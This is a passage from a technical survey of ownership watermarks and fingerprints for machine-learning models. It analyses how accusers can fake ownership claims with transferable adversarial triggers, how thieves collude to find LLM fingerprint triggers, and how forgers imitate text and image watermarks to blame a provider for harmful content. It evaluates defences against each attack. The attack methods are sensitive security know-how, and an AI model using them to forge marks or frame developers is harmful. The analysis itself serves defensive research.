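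In the MeMark experiments, the largest model carries 64 bits, and the test requires 51 matches. If each bit has an even chance of matching, a random key passes with a probability of 9.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about 2<sup>−20</sup>. Riaño and colleagues tried 30,000 random keys on 21 versions of the model, which makes 630,000 pairs. At that probability, they would expect 0.6 passes on average, and they observed none. An accuser who registered that many keys and tested them on that many models would have about a 45% chance of at least one false match if the pairs were independent. Riaño and colleagues sensibly count a key as a false positive if it passes on any of the 21 versions, since dividing by the number of pairs instead of keys would make the same error look 21 times rarer.

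*Membership is Ownership* (2026) tests whether a suspect image generator has memorized images from the owner's training set, and limits the chance of a false accusation to one in a million per claim. That limit is strict for a single dispute, but testing 1,000 registered claims against 1,000 models could still produce one false pass on average.

A registry can limit *N* by charging for each entry and recording who made it. It must also ensure that each entry contains only one key. Otherwise, an accuser could use a hash tree, which combines many hashes into one, to commit to a million trigger sets with a single published value and later reveal only the set that worked. A timestamp service that accepts anonymous hashes has the same weakness, because the judge can't count the accuser's other entries.

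### Inputs that mislead most models

The bound above covers keys that match by luck. Liu and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2024) showed that an accuser can do far better with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often barely visible changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Many of them transfer, meaning an input made to mislead one model also misleads others trained on similar data.

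The accuser trains a model for the same task as the future suspect model, and several independent helper models. The accuser then alters ordinary images until all these models tend to give the same wrong answer, and registers the images and answers as a trigger set. This requires only data similar to the suspect's training data. The set looks to the judge like a genuine trigger set.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six:

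- Adi and colleagues' trigger sets;
- EWE, which trains the mark to share internal features with ordinary data so that removing it costs accuracy;
- a "blind watermark", whose triggers look almost identical to normal images;
- DAWN, which takes its triggers from clients' queries;
- a fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues, made of adversarial examples that are supposed to transfer only to stolen copies;
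- dataset inference, which measures how far the owner's training images lie from the suspect model's decision boundaries.

Dataset inference has no assigned answers to match, so the accuser instead alters the training images to move them further from those boundaries.

Each attack used 100 triggers and changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. The tests covered ten classes of ImageNet photographs, CIFAR-10, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with two labels. Liu and colleagues trained the suspect models themselves for the first two datasets. For CelebA, they targeted Amazon's Rekognition service, whose architecture and training data they did not know.

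The attack needed little computing time. Training each of the two to ten helper models took 11 to 68 minutes, and preparing the triggers then took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The accuser's model could also be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the mixed threshold described below for every scheme, against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy.

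### Match rates against three thresholds

Liu and colleagues consider three ways for a judge to set the threshold in advance. In each, the judge acts as an honest owner by training a model and making a trigger set. The *independent* threshold is the highest match rate among several unrelated models. The *extracted* threshold is the lowest match rate among several copies derived from the judge's own model. The *mixed* threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice, is the average match rate over both groups.

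The table shows the falsely accused model's match rate, followed in brackets by the mixed and extracted thresholds. For dataset inference, the numbers are normalized effect sizes instead of match rates. All numbers are percentages. The accuser's model and the suspect model had different architectures and training data, which is the hardest tested case for the accuser.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebA, against Rekognition |
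|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3 (29.0; 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5; 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4; 59.0) |
| EWE | 69.3 (32.9; 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5; 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9; 2.0) |
| Blind watermark | 94.3 (61.5; 100) | 72.6 (65.0; 100) | 68.4 (55.5; 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5; 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5; 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0; 45.0) |
| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3 (57.5; 87.0) | 72.6 (30.0; 46.0) | 68.4 (28.5; 36.0) |
| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4; 72.8) | 100 (69.6; 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1; 8.2) |

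The false claims exceed the mixed threshold in all 18 cases and the extracted threshold in 15. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark resisted at the extracted threshold, but in their results DAWN also resisted on CIFAR-10, where its false claims matched 69.3% of the time, below its extracted threshold of 76.0%. DAWN's false claims did exceed that threshold when the two models shared an architecture (100%) or training data (78.3%). The paper also reports that false claims made with a weaker model, with 80% accuracy, exceeded the extracted threshold on CIFAR-10 for every scheme except the blind watermark and Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint. That would include DAWN, which is hard to reconcile with the 69.3% from a better model.

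The blind watermark's resistance has little practical value. Its extracted threshold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is 100%, so a real copy would go undetected if it failed on a single trigger.

In the 15 successful cases, the innocent model scored higher than at least one real copy of a marked model, so any threshold low enough to catch every copy would also have implicated the innocent developer. The problem comes from calibrating on honest triggers, which measures how often unrelated models match those triggers but not how often they match a set designed to transfer.

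Even without an attacker, dataset inference did not fully separate independent models from real copies. On all three datasets, the highest score among independent models was above the lowest score among real copies (90.0% against 72.8% on CIFAR-10). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the method's tendency, found in earlier work, to mistake models trained on similar data for stolen ones. Rekognition scored 0.0 in the honest test, so CelebA was probably not in its training data, yet the altered images raised its score to 99.9%.

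### When more queries help the forger

Adding queries protects an innocent model from a false claim only if its match rate is below the threshold. Triggers prepared in advance can raise that rate above the threshold, and then adding queries makes a false pass more likely.

The next table compares two match rates at a threshold of 50%. The first, 25.7%, is the highest that Liu and colleagues measured on unmarked models for Adi and colleagues' honest triggers on CelebA. The second, 68%, is the rate that false claims reached against Rekognition. The calculation treats the queries as independent.

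| Queries | Matches required | Innocent model passes with honest triggers (25.7%) | Innocent model passes with prepared triggers (68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8.7% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 50 | about 1 in 6 million | 99.994% |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 2<sup>−199</sup> | fails with a probability of about 2<sup>−106</sup> |

A judge who raises the number of queries from 10 to 1,000 to be careful therefore makes the wrong verdict practically certain. The result would also look overwhelming, because if the judge assumes a chance match rate of 25.7%, the binomial formula gives 680 matches out of 1,000 a rarity of hundreds of bits. That figure depends on a false assumption about the triggers.

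If the threshold is above the forger's match rate, more queries make a false claim less likely to pass. At DAWN's extracted threshold, a false claim with a match rate of 69.3% would pass by luck about 6% of the time with 100 queries, but only about once in a million times with 1,000.

### Whether a joint hash would stop the attack

In ROSE, a hash of all the trigger images together determines every label, so changing one image redraws all the labels. Liu and colleagues did not test such a scheme, so what follows is an inference from how the two methods work.

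The results for DAWN don't settle the question, although DAWN also derives its labels from a keyed hash. DAWN deliberately ignores small changes to an image, because otherwise a client could detect a false answer by repeating a query with slight variations. More than 88% of the adversarial examples therefore kept their original label, and the accuser could discard the rest. An exact hash would give an altered image a new label.

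If the scheme uses an exact joint hash, the accuser could first make images to which most models give the same wrong answer, no matter which wrong answer it is, and then run the same pixel-bit search as a forger attacking ROSE. The accuser has to aim somewhat above the threshold because the suspect model will answer a few of the images differently.

With a joint hash, making a false claim should therefore take about as many hashes as forging a key for a stolen model, but that number is large only if the threshold is strict. With ten classes and 100 triggers, a threshold of 46 matches would require about 2^65 hashes. The mixed threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10 would require only about ten million.

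The hash can't help when a model has only two classes, as with Rekognition's face labels in the test above. The judge accepts only wrong labels, and each image has just one wrong label, so the label is the same whatever the hash is.

*Chain & Hash* is probably vulnerable because its threshold is low and the response list Russinovich and colleagues describe includes common answers such as "Sure". An accuser could write ten questions that nearly every language model answers the same way, put those answers in the list and vary the unused entries, as in the attack on a stolen model. The judge could detect this by asking a few unrelated models the same questions.

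### Triggers that the judge generates or checks

The most direct defence is for the judge to generate the triggers. For an ordinary trigger-set watermark, the judge would give them to the owner before training. Every owner would then have to deal with the judge for every model, although few models will ever be disputed. The judge would also hold the secret triggers of all these models, so a leak would let thieves remove many marks at once.

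Fingerprints avoid most of this work because an owner only needs to register a commitment to the model, and the judge can generate the fingerprint from it if a dispute arises. The method doesn't suit DAWN, whose triggers come from clients, or dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand. In iSeal, a language-model fingerprint by Xiong and colleagues, the judge assigns the queries and responses. They argue that this prevents an accuser from passing off a model's existing behaviour as a fingerprint.

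Cryptographic proofs that the accuser followed the correct procedure have limited use. Liu and colleagues point out that such a proof can cover the steps after the accuser picks the triggers, but not the choice of triggers. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to include the training of the accuser's model, which they think would take far too much computation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge instead train several independent models, test the accuser's triggers on them, and reject the claim if every model appears stolen. Training these models takes modest compute for small image classifiers but a very large amount for tasks that need large models. An accuser could also learn about the judge's models through repeated disputes and prepare triggers that don't make them appear stolen, so the judge has to limit or charge for disputes.

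The exact rule matters a great deal if the accuser can control how widely the triggers transfer. Suppose they pass on a share *s* of independent models, and the suspect and the judge's *n* models are random draws from the same population. If the judge rejects the claim only when all *n* models pass, the false claim succeeds with probability *s*(1 − *s*<sup>n</sup>). With ten models, the accuser can raise this to 72% by choosing triggers that pass on about 79% of models. If the judge rejects the claim when even one independent model passes, the probability is

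*s*(1 − *s*)<sup>n</sup>.

If a false claim has probability *s* of passing on each unrelated model, independently of the others, the chance that it passes on the suspect and fails on all *n* independent models is *s*(1 − *s*)^*n*. This chance is highest at *s* = 1/(*n* + 1), where it equals 3.5% for ten models. Reducing this maximum to one in 1,000 takes about 370 models. A judge can learn more by comparing match rates instead of only passes and failures. If the suspect matches 94% of the triggers and the independent models match about as many, the result is not evidence of copying.

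*Membership is Ownership* includes a check of this kind, which requires the accuser's model to be distinguishable from public models that were not trained on the claimed images. The one-in-a-million limit on false accusations doesn't depend on this check, since requiring a second test can only make them rarer.

### Training models to resist the triggers

Developers can also make their own models harder to mislead by including adversarial examples in training. When Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the match rate of false claims fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, and the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. They report that this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual.

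Even then, 32.5% is above the mixed threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' scheme. An accuser can also make larger changes to the images, although the judge may then notice them. The burden also falls on the wrong party, because honest developers would have to accept slower training and a less accurate model to protect themselves from other people's claims.

DAWN allows a more specific defence, in which clients sign their queries so that the accuser can't alter them later. Signing every query adds a lot of overhead, so clients could instead periodically sign a single hash that covers many queries. The accuser could still work with a dishonest client who submits prepared images from the start.

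### FIT-Print's targeted fingerprints

*FIT-Print* attempts to make transferable claims harder to construct. According to the paper, many fingerprints accept any similarity between two models, which gives an accuser many ways to succeed. The paper attacks methods that compare the models' full outputs, rather than looking for wrong labels, by using images that are unusually easy to classify. Independent models all classify these images correctly with high confidence, so their outputs look alike.

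This attack reduced the measured distance between independent models for all three methods tested. The paper describes the resulting distances as about equal to or below the average for real copies. They were below it on both datasets with ModelDiff, which compares how outputs change between pairs of inputs, but still clearly above it with Zest, which compares the image regions that influence each model (0.114 against 0.095 on dog photographs).

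FIT-Print requires the owner to register a target, by default a 256-bit picture of a file and a pen. The owner then adjusts test images until the protected model's outputs encode the target. In one version, FIT-ModelDiff, each bit depends on whether an image and its altered copy produce similar enough outputs. In the other, FIT-LIME, the verifier hides different blocks of an image, measures how uncertain the model becomes, and reads one bit from each block's estimated influence.

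The claim passes if at most 31.6% of the bits are wrong, which allows 80 errors. If each bit independently had a 50% chance of matching, the claim would pass with a probability of 9.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or about 2<sup>−30</sup>.

Both versions recognized all 48 reused models, including pruned, further-trained and extracted copies and models adapted to other tasks. None of the 144 comparisons with independent models passed, whereas five earlier black-box methods had false-alarm rates of 4.0% to 39.6%. In another test, an accuser optimized the images on several independent models to improve transfer, but the error rates on other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

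These are good results, but they don't establish the 30-bit figure. If the 144 comparisons were independent, they would put the false-alarm rate below about 2% with 95% confidence, but they probably aren't, because many of the models share an origin. The proof assumes that an accuser who doesn't know the suspect model will match each bit half the time. The accuser in Liu and colleagues' attack doesn't know the suspect model either, yet gets far more matches than chance would produce. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

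The coin-flip assumption fails most clearly when the verifier sees only the model's top answer instead of its probabilities. In that setting, independent models tested with FIT-ModelDiff had an average bit error rate of 36.9% instead of 50%. If each bit erred independently at that rate, an unrelated model would pass the 256-bit test about 3% of the time, which amounts to about 5 bits of protection. None of the independent models in the experiment passed, but the threshold needs to be calibrated separately for this setting.

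### Shared base models and language models

False claims become easier when many developers build on the same public model. *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Developers can adapt CLIP with soft prompts, small sets of learned numbers that leave the model itself unchanged. An accuser with access only to plain CLIP could make adversarial images, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels, that also misled versions with independently trained prompts.

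In the same work, three existing fingerprinting methods wrongly identified independent prompts as copies, even without an attack. The prompts came from separate samples of the same image collection, and two of the methods reported a 100% match.

SWAP uses a secret order of classes as its watermark instead of a wrong label. The owner adds several invented classes and trains the prompt so that CLIP always ranks them in a chosen order, without changing its normal answer. Ten invented classes have 3.6 million possible orders, so a random order provides at most 22 bits. Testing more images adds little evidence if a model ranks the invented classes in nearly the same order every time. An accuser might register the order that plain CLIP already produces, so the judge should check that order before accepting a claim.

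White-box keys are probably less likely to transfer between independently trained networks, because a position inside one network has no fixed counterpart in another. When Riaño and colleagues tried to align an unrelated network with a marked one, 53% of the bits were wrong. However, they tested an honest key. Models adapted from the same base keep much of its internal structure, so an accuser could fit a key to a public base model, register it and claim ownership of models later built on it.

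The same approach could work against language models, because many are adapted from a few public base models. The accuser's registration would be older than the adapted model but newer than its base, so the judge must also test the triggers on the base and reject any claim that passes there.

The attacks described above all target image classifiers or CLIP, so there is little direct evidence for language models. *FIT-Print* recovered its fingerprints from the older language models GPT-2 and BERT with error rates of at most 18.8%, but that shows only that the owner's claim works. The threat model for PROSE, by Sun and colleagues, covers people who try to remove the mark but not dishonest accusers.

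PROSE could be vulnerable because the accuser chooses the private sentence structures. Someone could register a structure that many models already use to finish a maths answer, and future models would then match it without the accuser having marked anything. The judge can check for this by asking existing public models the same 100 questions, which takes much less work than training independent image classifiers. But the accuser can run the same check before registering, so the judge should include models released after the registration date that have no connection to the accuser or the suspect.

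## Forgery by someone who has collected marked outputs or used triggers

An accuser can prepare a false claim without any contact with a marked model. Other forgers learn from a mark that is already in use, because each ownership test can expose triggers and every customer of a generative model that marks its outputs receives samples of the mark.

### Triggers that work only once

Testing a suspect's service reveals the triggers to it. Xiong and colleagues describe a thief who obtains a secret question and its answer during a legal dispute and shares them with other thieves, who then train the answer out of their own copies. A service can also filter out the leaked questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore assume that, in the worst case, a trigger becomes public and useless after one test.

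Adi and colleagues propose several trigger sets, one per dispute. This solves the problem only if one set reveals nothing about the others, so they choose both images and labels at random. Instructional Fingerprinting lacks this protection because several prompts share one secret response, so a thief who has seen that response can block it whatever the prompt. The commitment should fix the order of the sets, as well as the order of triggers within each set, because choosing among 100 sets after querying the suspect model reduces the evidence by about 7 bits.

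The number of sets depends on how many triggers the model can hold. Nasery and colleagues measured this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When the triggers were ordinary English questions paired with random answers, the model's benchmark scores dropped significantly beyond 256 triggers. Scores fell less when the questions were random strings, but a service can easily recognize and block those.

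They solve this by keeping the English questions and choosing less surprising answers. For each question, they rank the possible next words by probability, skip the top ones that together account for 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. The model could then hold 24,576 triggers without a significant loss.

Further training erases some of these triggers. When Nasery and colleagues embedded 8,192 in a model and then trained it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, just over 60% survived. The number of tests the triggers allow depends on how often an unmarked model would give the assigned answers by chance. Before marking, the model gave those answers an average probability of 1.4%. At that rate, a test with 50 triggers and a threshold of 20 matches provides about 78 bits and rarely misses a copy that kept 60% of the mark, so 8,192 triggers are enough for 163 tests.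 Nasery and colleagues' own formula uses a more cautious rate of one third. At that rate and a threshold of 50%, a 64-bit test needs about 750 triggers, so 8,192 are enough for only ten tests.

Companies that hold differently marked copies of a model can find triggers without waiting for a test. They send each query to all their copies and refuse to answer if the copies disagree. To prevent this, Nasery and colleagues assign each trigger to a random subset of copies, so that some triggers appear in every copy the group holds. In their experiment with 2,048 copies, each trigger had a 24.3% chance of being in any one copy. Three colluding companies would therefore share about 29 of 2,048 triggers. With more than 2,048 triggers in total, or about 500 per copy, the owner could almost always identify at least one of the three. Identifying a member of a larger group takes many more triggers, but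 each extra member also makes the group's service more expensive to run.

### Proving a match without revealing the triggers

Adi and colleagues' zero-knowledge protocol lets an owner run any number of tests with the same triggers. The owner proves that the secret triggers open the published commitments and that the model returns enough of the assigned labels, without revealing anything else. The protocol can't establish that the labels are wrong, because a person has to look at the images to decide that. The owner therefore reveals a random sample:

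1. The owner creates 4*n* triggers and publishes commitments to all of them.
2. The owner hashes the commitments. Each bit of the result determines whether the owner must reveal one trigger, which exposes about half of them.
3. Anyone can check that the revealed triggers have wrong labels. The owner trains the model only on the hidden ones.
4. In each test, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the hidden triggers match their commitments and pass on the suspect model.

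If a cheater includes *m* correctly labelled photographs, the probability that all of them stay hidden is 2<sup>−m</sup>. Hiding more than *n* is therefore practically impossible, so at least half of the roughly 2*n* hidden triggers are valid, meaning wrongly labelled. All the errors that the test tolerates could fall on that half, so an overall error rate of ε can mean a rate of 2ε among the valid triggers.

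However, a cheat can repeat the draw by changing one random string in a commitment, which changes the hash. About 2<sup>60</sup> tries would be enough to hide 60 ordinary photographs with correct labels. With 256 hidden triggers and ten classes, about 20 of the others would match by chance, so any good classifier would match on about 80, or 31%. The threshold has to be well above 31%.

A judge who suspects a false claim can also try the revealed half of the triggers on independent models while the hidden half stays secret. Adi and colleagues do not discuss this use.

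Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of the proof as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) provides one for a white-box mark, using a short proof that anyone can check with a public verification key. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that the computationally intensive preparation of the verification circuit happens only once, before any dispute. Adi and colleagues' protocol is interactive, and *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) points out that the prover must repeat an interactive proof for every new verifier.

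*ZKROWNN* assumes that the owner follows the protocol, and this assumption excludes the forgers discussed so far. A forger who has fitted a key to a model can truthfully prove that the key works, so the date of the commitment still matters.

### Content that appears to come from a model

For generative models that put a keyed mark in their outputs, forgery means making content that appears to come from the model. The forger usually wants the provider blamed for harmful content and doesn't claim to own the model.

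Many text watermarks use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours the green ones. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how many standard deviations the count is above the average for unmarked text. A forger who collects enough marked text can learn to imitate the pattern without the key.

In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) measured how often forgery succeeds as the forger collects more marked responses. A forger with the provider's own model and 100 marked responses produced harmful text that passed the detector in 9% of attempts. With 10,000 responses, the success rate was 79%, and a forger with a weaker model reached 63%.

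Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, give a definition of unforgeability for this setting. The attacker can query the marked model and knows the attribution key *ak*, which tests content, but not the key that creates the mark. *Q* is the set of all responses the attacker has received. The watermark is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing content *x* for which

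Attribute<sub>ak</sub>(*x*) = true and *x* ∉ *Q*.

The second condition prevents the attacker from winning by copying a response.

A detector that tolerates edits can't meet this definition. Suppose the model writes a long report concluding that a bridge is safe, and the forger inserts the word "not". A robust detector still accepts the text because almost every token is unchanged. But the edited report is not in *Q*, so the forger has won after a single query.

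Zhao and colleagues suggest using two separate tests for the same mark. A robust test finds AI-generated content, and a strict test attributes only exact copies to the model. If the strict test uses digital signatures, the provider can publish the key for it without making forgery easier. However, changing a single word prevents attribution. Another option is to relax the definition of unforgeability so that it rules out only forgeries that differ substantially from every response in *Q*. *DHMark* (2026) finds the same conflict between authenticity and tolerance of edits in text marks that the public can verify.

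### Choosing one of several keys for each response

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence that works with existing marks. The provider holds *r* keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tests all *r* keys and accepts content only if it matches exactly one. Content that matches none is not the provider's, and content that matches two or more is probably forged, because a forger who learns from a mixture of responses tends to reproduce several marks at once.

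Their theorem assumes that a forged text triggers each key with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of triggering exactly one key is then

*r* · *p* · (1 − *p*)<sup>r − 1</sup> ≤ (1 − 1/*r*)<sup>r − 1</sup>.

The left side is largest at *p* = 1/*r*, which gives the bound on the right. The number of collected samples doesn't appear in the bound because more samples can only change *p*, and the bound already assumes the best *p* for the forger. A forger who imitates the marks too well fails because the forgery triggers several keys.

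The upper bound on a forged text's chance of passing is 42% with four keys, or about 1.2 bits of protection, and never falls below 37% however many keys the provider uses. At the 42% limit, a forger who publishes five texts has a 94% chance that at least one passes. There is also a 78% chance that at least one of the five triggers several keys, which would alert the provider.

Testing more keys gives unmarked text more chances to pass by accident. To keep the total false-positive rate at α across r keys, the detector limits each key's rate to 1 − (1 − α)<sup>1/r</sup>, which raises the detection threshold. The table shows the threshold in standard deviations for α = 1%, assuming normally distributed scores. It also shows the forgery rates that Aremu and colleagues measured on harmful requests. In the first attack, the forger learned the mark's statistical patterns from marked text. In the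 second, the forger fine-tuned a model on the marked text.

| Keys | Detection threshold | Theorem's bound | Learned patterns | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | – | 75% | 82% |
| 2 | 2.57 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 3 | 2.71 | 44% | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.81 | 42% | 21% | 6% |
| 6 | 2.93 | 40% | 14% | not tested |
| 8 | 3.02 | 39% | 12% | not tested |

With four keys, the detector rejected 3% of the provider's genuine texts, compared with none for a single key. Part of the improvement comes from the forger having to learn a mixture of marks. Even if the detector had accepted texts with any number of keys, the first attack's success rate would have fallen from 75% to 51% with four keys.

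The independence assumption may not hold in practice. With two keys and Mistral-7B as the provider's model, forgery rates reached 53% and 56% for two marking methods, above the theorem's 50% bound. These rates include only harmful texts, so the detector may have accepted even more forgeries. Sampling error could explain some of the excess, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the forger can sort the responses by key and imitate only one. When Aremu and colleagues gave an attacker labelled samples from four keys, the success rate reached 65%. An attacker without labels, who grouped similar texts instead, succeeded up to 45% of the time against a mark whose green list depends on the context. Against Unigram, whose green list is fixed, that attacker's success rate rose from 18% with 100 samples per key to 62% with 5,000, so the number of samples matters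 again once the forger can separate the keys.

Forgers must not have access to the detector either. A forger who succeeds 42% of the time and could test each attempt would need only two or three attempts on average. *PVMark* (2025) lets a provider prove that it ran a text detector correctly without revealing the key. The provider also commits to the key, so it can't disown harmful text by testing it with a different key. But the proof still reveals the verdict, so a provider that tested any text on request would help forgers. *PP-Mark* (2026) instead attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each generated image, and anyone can check this proof together with the mark's detection score.

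### Forgeries made from a single image

Using several keys doesn't help when the forger copies the mark from one genuine output, because the forgery contains only one key. This is a practical problem for image generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. Some marks are stored in the signs of these numbers, and anyone with a similar model can approximately recover the numbers from an image. The forger can then use them to generate a new picture from a different prompt (reprompting) or slightly alter a real photograph until the model recovers the same numbers from it (imprinting).

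*Reject and Report* presents Tripwire-WM, which uses the sizes of the numbers to store a 128-bit summary of what the image shows. The generator first makes a draft image from the prompt, and a secret neural network computes the summary from that draft. The generator then produces the final image from numbers that contain the summary. Making two images raises the generation time from three seconds to six. A verifier recovers the summary and compares it with the image. If the mark is present but the summary describes something else, the verifier reports a forgery. If heavy processing has made the summary unreadable, the verifier normally rejects the image without reporting a forgery.

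The tests used two underlying marks and gave the forger the owner's model. On prompts from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, Tripwire-WM accepted 1.4% and 1.8% of reprompting forgeries, compared with 96% and 97% without it. On a second set of prompts, less similar to those used to train the secret network, it accepted 13.4% and 11.3%. It reported 78% to 94% of all these forgeries and raised false alarms on at most 1% of unaltered genuine images. It accepted no imprinting forgeries, but only 100 were tested in each setting, so the true rate could be as high as 3%.

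*Reject and Report* acknowledges that its protection depends on keeping the summarizing network secret, and that no proof shows attacking it is computationally hard. The network builds on three public image models. A forger who guessed one of them could get at most 9.2% of reprompting forgeries accepted. For a forger with all three, the rate rose to 60%, and with the network itself to 83%, using changes of only two brightness levels per pixel. An additional check stopped these attacks, but the paper does not test it against a forger who adapts to it.

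The other limit is that the summary distinguishes images only as finely as their prompts differ, so it separates a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. Even among unrelated prompts, 1.4% of image pairs were similar enough to pass, so the 128-bit summary provides only about 6 bits of protection. A forger can improve these odds by starting from a genuine image close to the intended forgery. On the second set of prompts, the acceptance rate rose from 4% for the least similar tenth of prompt pairs to about a quarter for the most similar tenth.

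## Telling a marked model from an unmarked one

A thief who knows that a model is marked can try to remove the mark or refuse to answer the owner's verification queries. Some defences against forgery make the mark easier to notice, because a longer signature changes the parameters more and a stricter test needs more queries.

An outsider can look for a mark in the model's parameters, in its answers to ordinary inputs or, if they run the model as a service, in the queries they receive. These tests need different access, and one can easily detect a mark that another misses.

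### The distinguisher's advantage

Cryptographers measure a detection test by its advantage, the difference between how often it raises an alarm when there is something to find and how often it does so when there isn't:

*Adv* = |Pr["marked" | marked model] − Pr["marked" | unmarked model]|.

In the parameter test, the outsider receives all the weights of one model. In the answer test, the outsider sends *q* ordinary inputs and sees only the answers. (Here *q* is the number of queries, not the match rate of a stolen copy as in earlier sections.) The query test varies the traffic instead of the model. The service receives *k* inputs, either from an owner running an ownership test or from an ordinary client, and the advantage measures how much its alarm rate differs between the two cases.

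A test with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 1 never errs. If marked and unmarked models are equally common, an accuracy of 95% corresponds to an advantage of 0.9. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) instead subtract one half from the accuracy, so their figure for the same test would be 0.45.

A mark is undetectable in the cryptographic sense if every test with realistic computing power has at most a negligible advantage over guessing when telling a marked model from an unmarked one. This is a much stronger claim than that a few particular detectors failed.

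### Ordinary answers

Suppose a mark changes the answers to a fraction *d* of ordinary inputs. If an outsider sends *q* random inputs, the chance of meeting at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>q</sup>.

This is also an upper limit on the advantage in telling the marked model from the same model without the mark, since the two give identical answers unless a query hits an input whose answer was changed. The table uses two shares of changed inputs, 0.5%, which is the most that DAWN falsifies, and 0.001%, or one input in 100,000.

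| Ordinary inputs sent | *d* = 0.5% | *d* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

A tester needs 139 inputs for an even chance of finding a trigger at the higher rate, and about 69,000 at the lower one. Trigger sets made of abstract images are even harder to find this way, because ordinary inputs almost never resemble them.

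An outsider who receives a deliberately wrong answer cannot tell it from an ordinary error. A classifier with 93% accuracy gets seven inputs in 100 wrong, and a mark that falsifies 0.5% of the answers raises its error rate from 7% to about 7.5%. The outsider would need about 34,000 labelled inputs to tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, and would also have to know the unmarked model's error rate exactly, which nobody does in practice. The error rates of Adi and colleagues' marked and unmarked classifiers differed by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as the increase the outsider is trying to detect.

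An outsider needs a reference that shows what the model would have answered without the mark. Two copies with different marks can serve as references for each other, as in the collusion Nasery and colleagues studied. A public base model can also help if the owner added the mark while adapting it, although most of the differences between the two models will come from the rest of the training.

### Traces in the parameters

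White-box marks change the weights directly. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that Uchida and colleagues' method alters the statistical distribution of a model's weights. They could use this change to detect the mark and estimate the signature's length, and they used the length to overwrite the mark. *DICTION* (2022) notes that the change is strongest in the marked layer.

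A simple calculation shows why both the length and the strength of a mark leave traces. To protect the bits in Uchida and colleagues' scheme against later changes, the owner wants every weighted sum to lie some distance *m* from zero. If the key matrix has random entries with a variance of 1 and the original weights contribute little to the sums, the smallest change that gives *t* bits this margin alters each of *n* weights by about

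*m* · √(*t* / (*n*(*n* − *t*))).

With the 576 averaged weights used in the experiment, lengthening the mark from 64 to 256 bits makes the typical change 2.5 times as large. Doubling the margin doubles the typical change. The owner can make the mark fainter by accepting a smaller margin, but further training will then flip bits more easily.

Trigger sets also leave traces in a network's weights. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a property inference attack, which trains a classifier on the weights of many marked and unmarked networks. The paper reports that the classifier could fully separate networks with trigger-set marks from those without.

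*RIGA*, a later scheme by Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), trains the model against such a detector. The owner first trains unmarked models, 500 per task in the paper's experiments. While the marked model trains, the detector, a second network, learns to distinguish its weights from those of the unmarked models, and a penalty pushes the marked model's weights towards values that the detector can't distinguish. The detector receives the weights in sorted order because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

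*RIGA* tested its hiding step with property inference on models carrying 256-bit watermarks. The attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the marked layer. Without hiding, detection accuracy rose above 95% for two early schemes, Uchida and colleagues' and DeepSigns, and for *RIGA*'s own embedding method. With hiding, accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, so the attacker's advantage fell from about 0.9, usually to about 0.2 or less.

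An advantage of 0.2 is still useful to someone who can examine several models from the same owner. If the owner marks either all of them or none, and the detector's errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 models is right about 85% of the time. The experiment used only one family of detectors, so another family might do better. For large models, the main obstacle is having to train hundreds of unmarked models to learn what normal weights look like.

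### The shape of decision trees

The size of decision trees can reveal a watermark, even though they have no weights to analyse. In Calzavara and colleagues' scheme, the trees that must misclassify the triggers (signature bit 1) tend to grow larger than the others. To hide this, the owner trains an ordinary forest, measures the depth and leaf count of its trees, and limits both in the marked trees to one standard deviation below the average.

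They then tried to read the signature from the finished forest by guessing 1 for every tree larger than average and 0 for every smaller one. Half the bits were 1, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Dataset | Trees | Correct from depth | Correct from number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 90 | 57 | 46 |
| Breast cancer | 70 | 46 | 39 |
| ijcnn1 | 80 | 40 | 37 |

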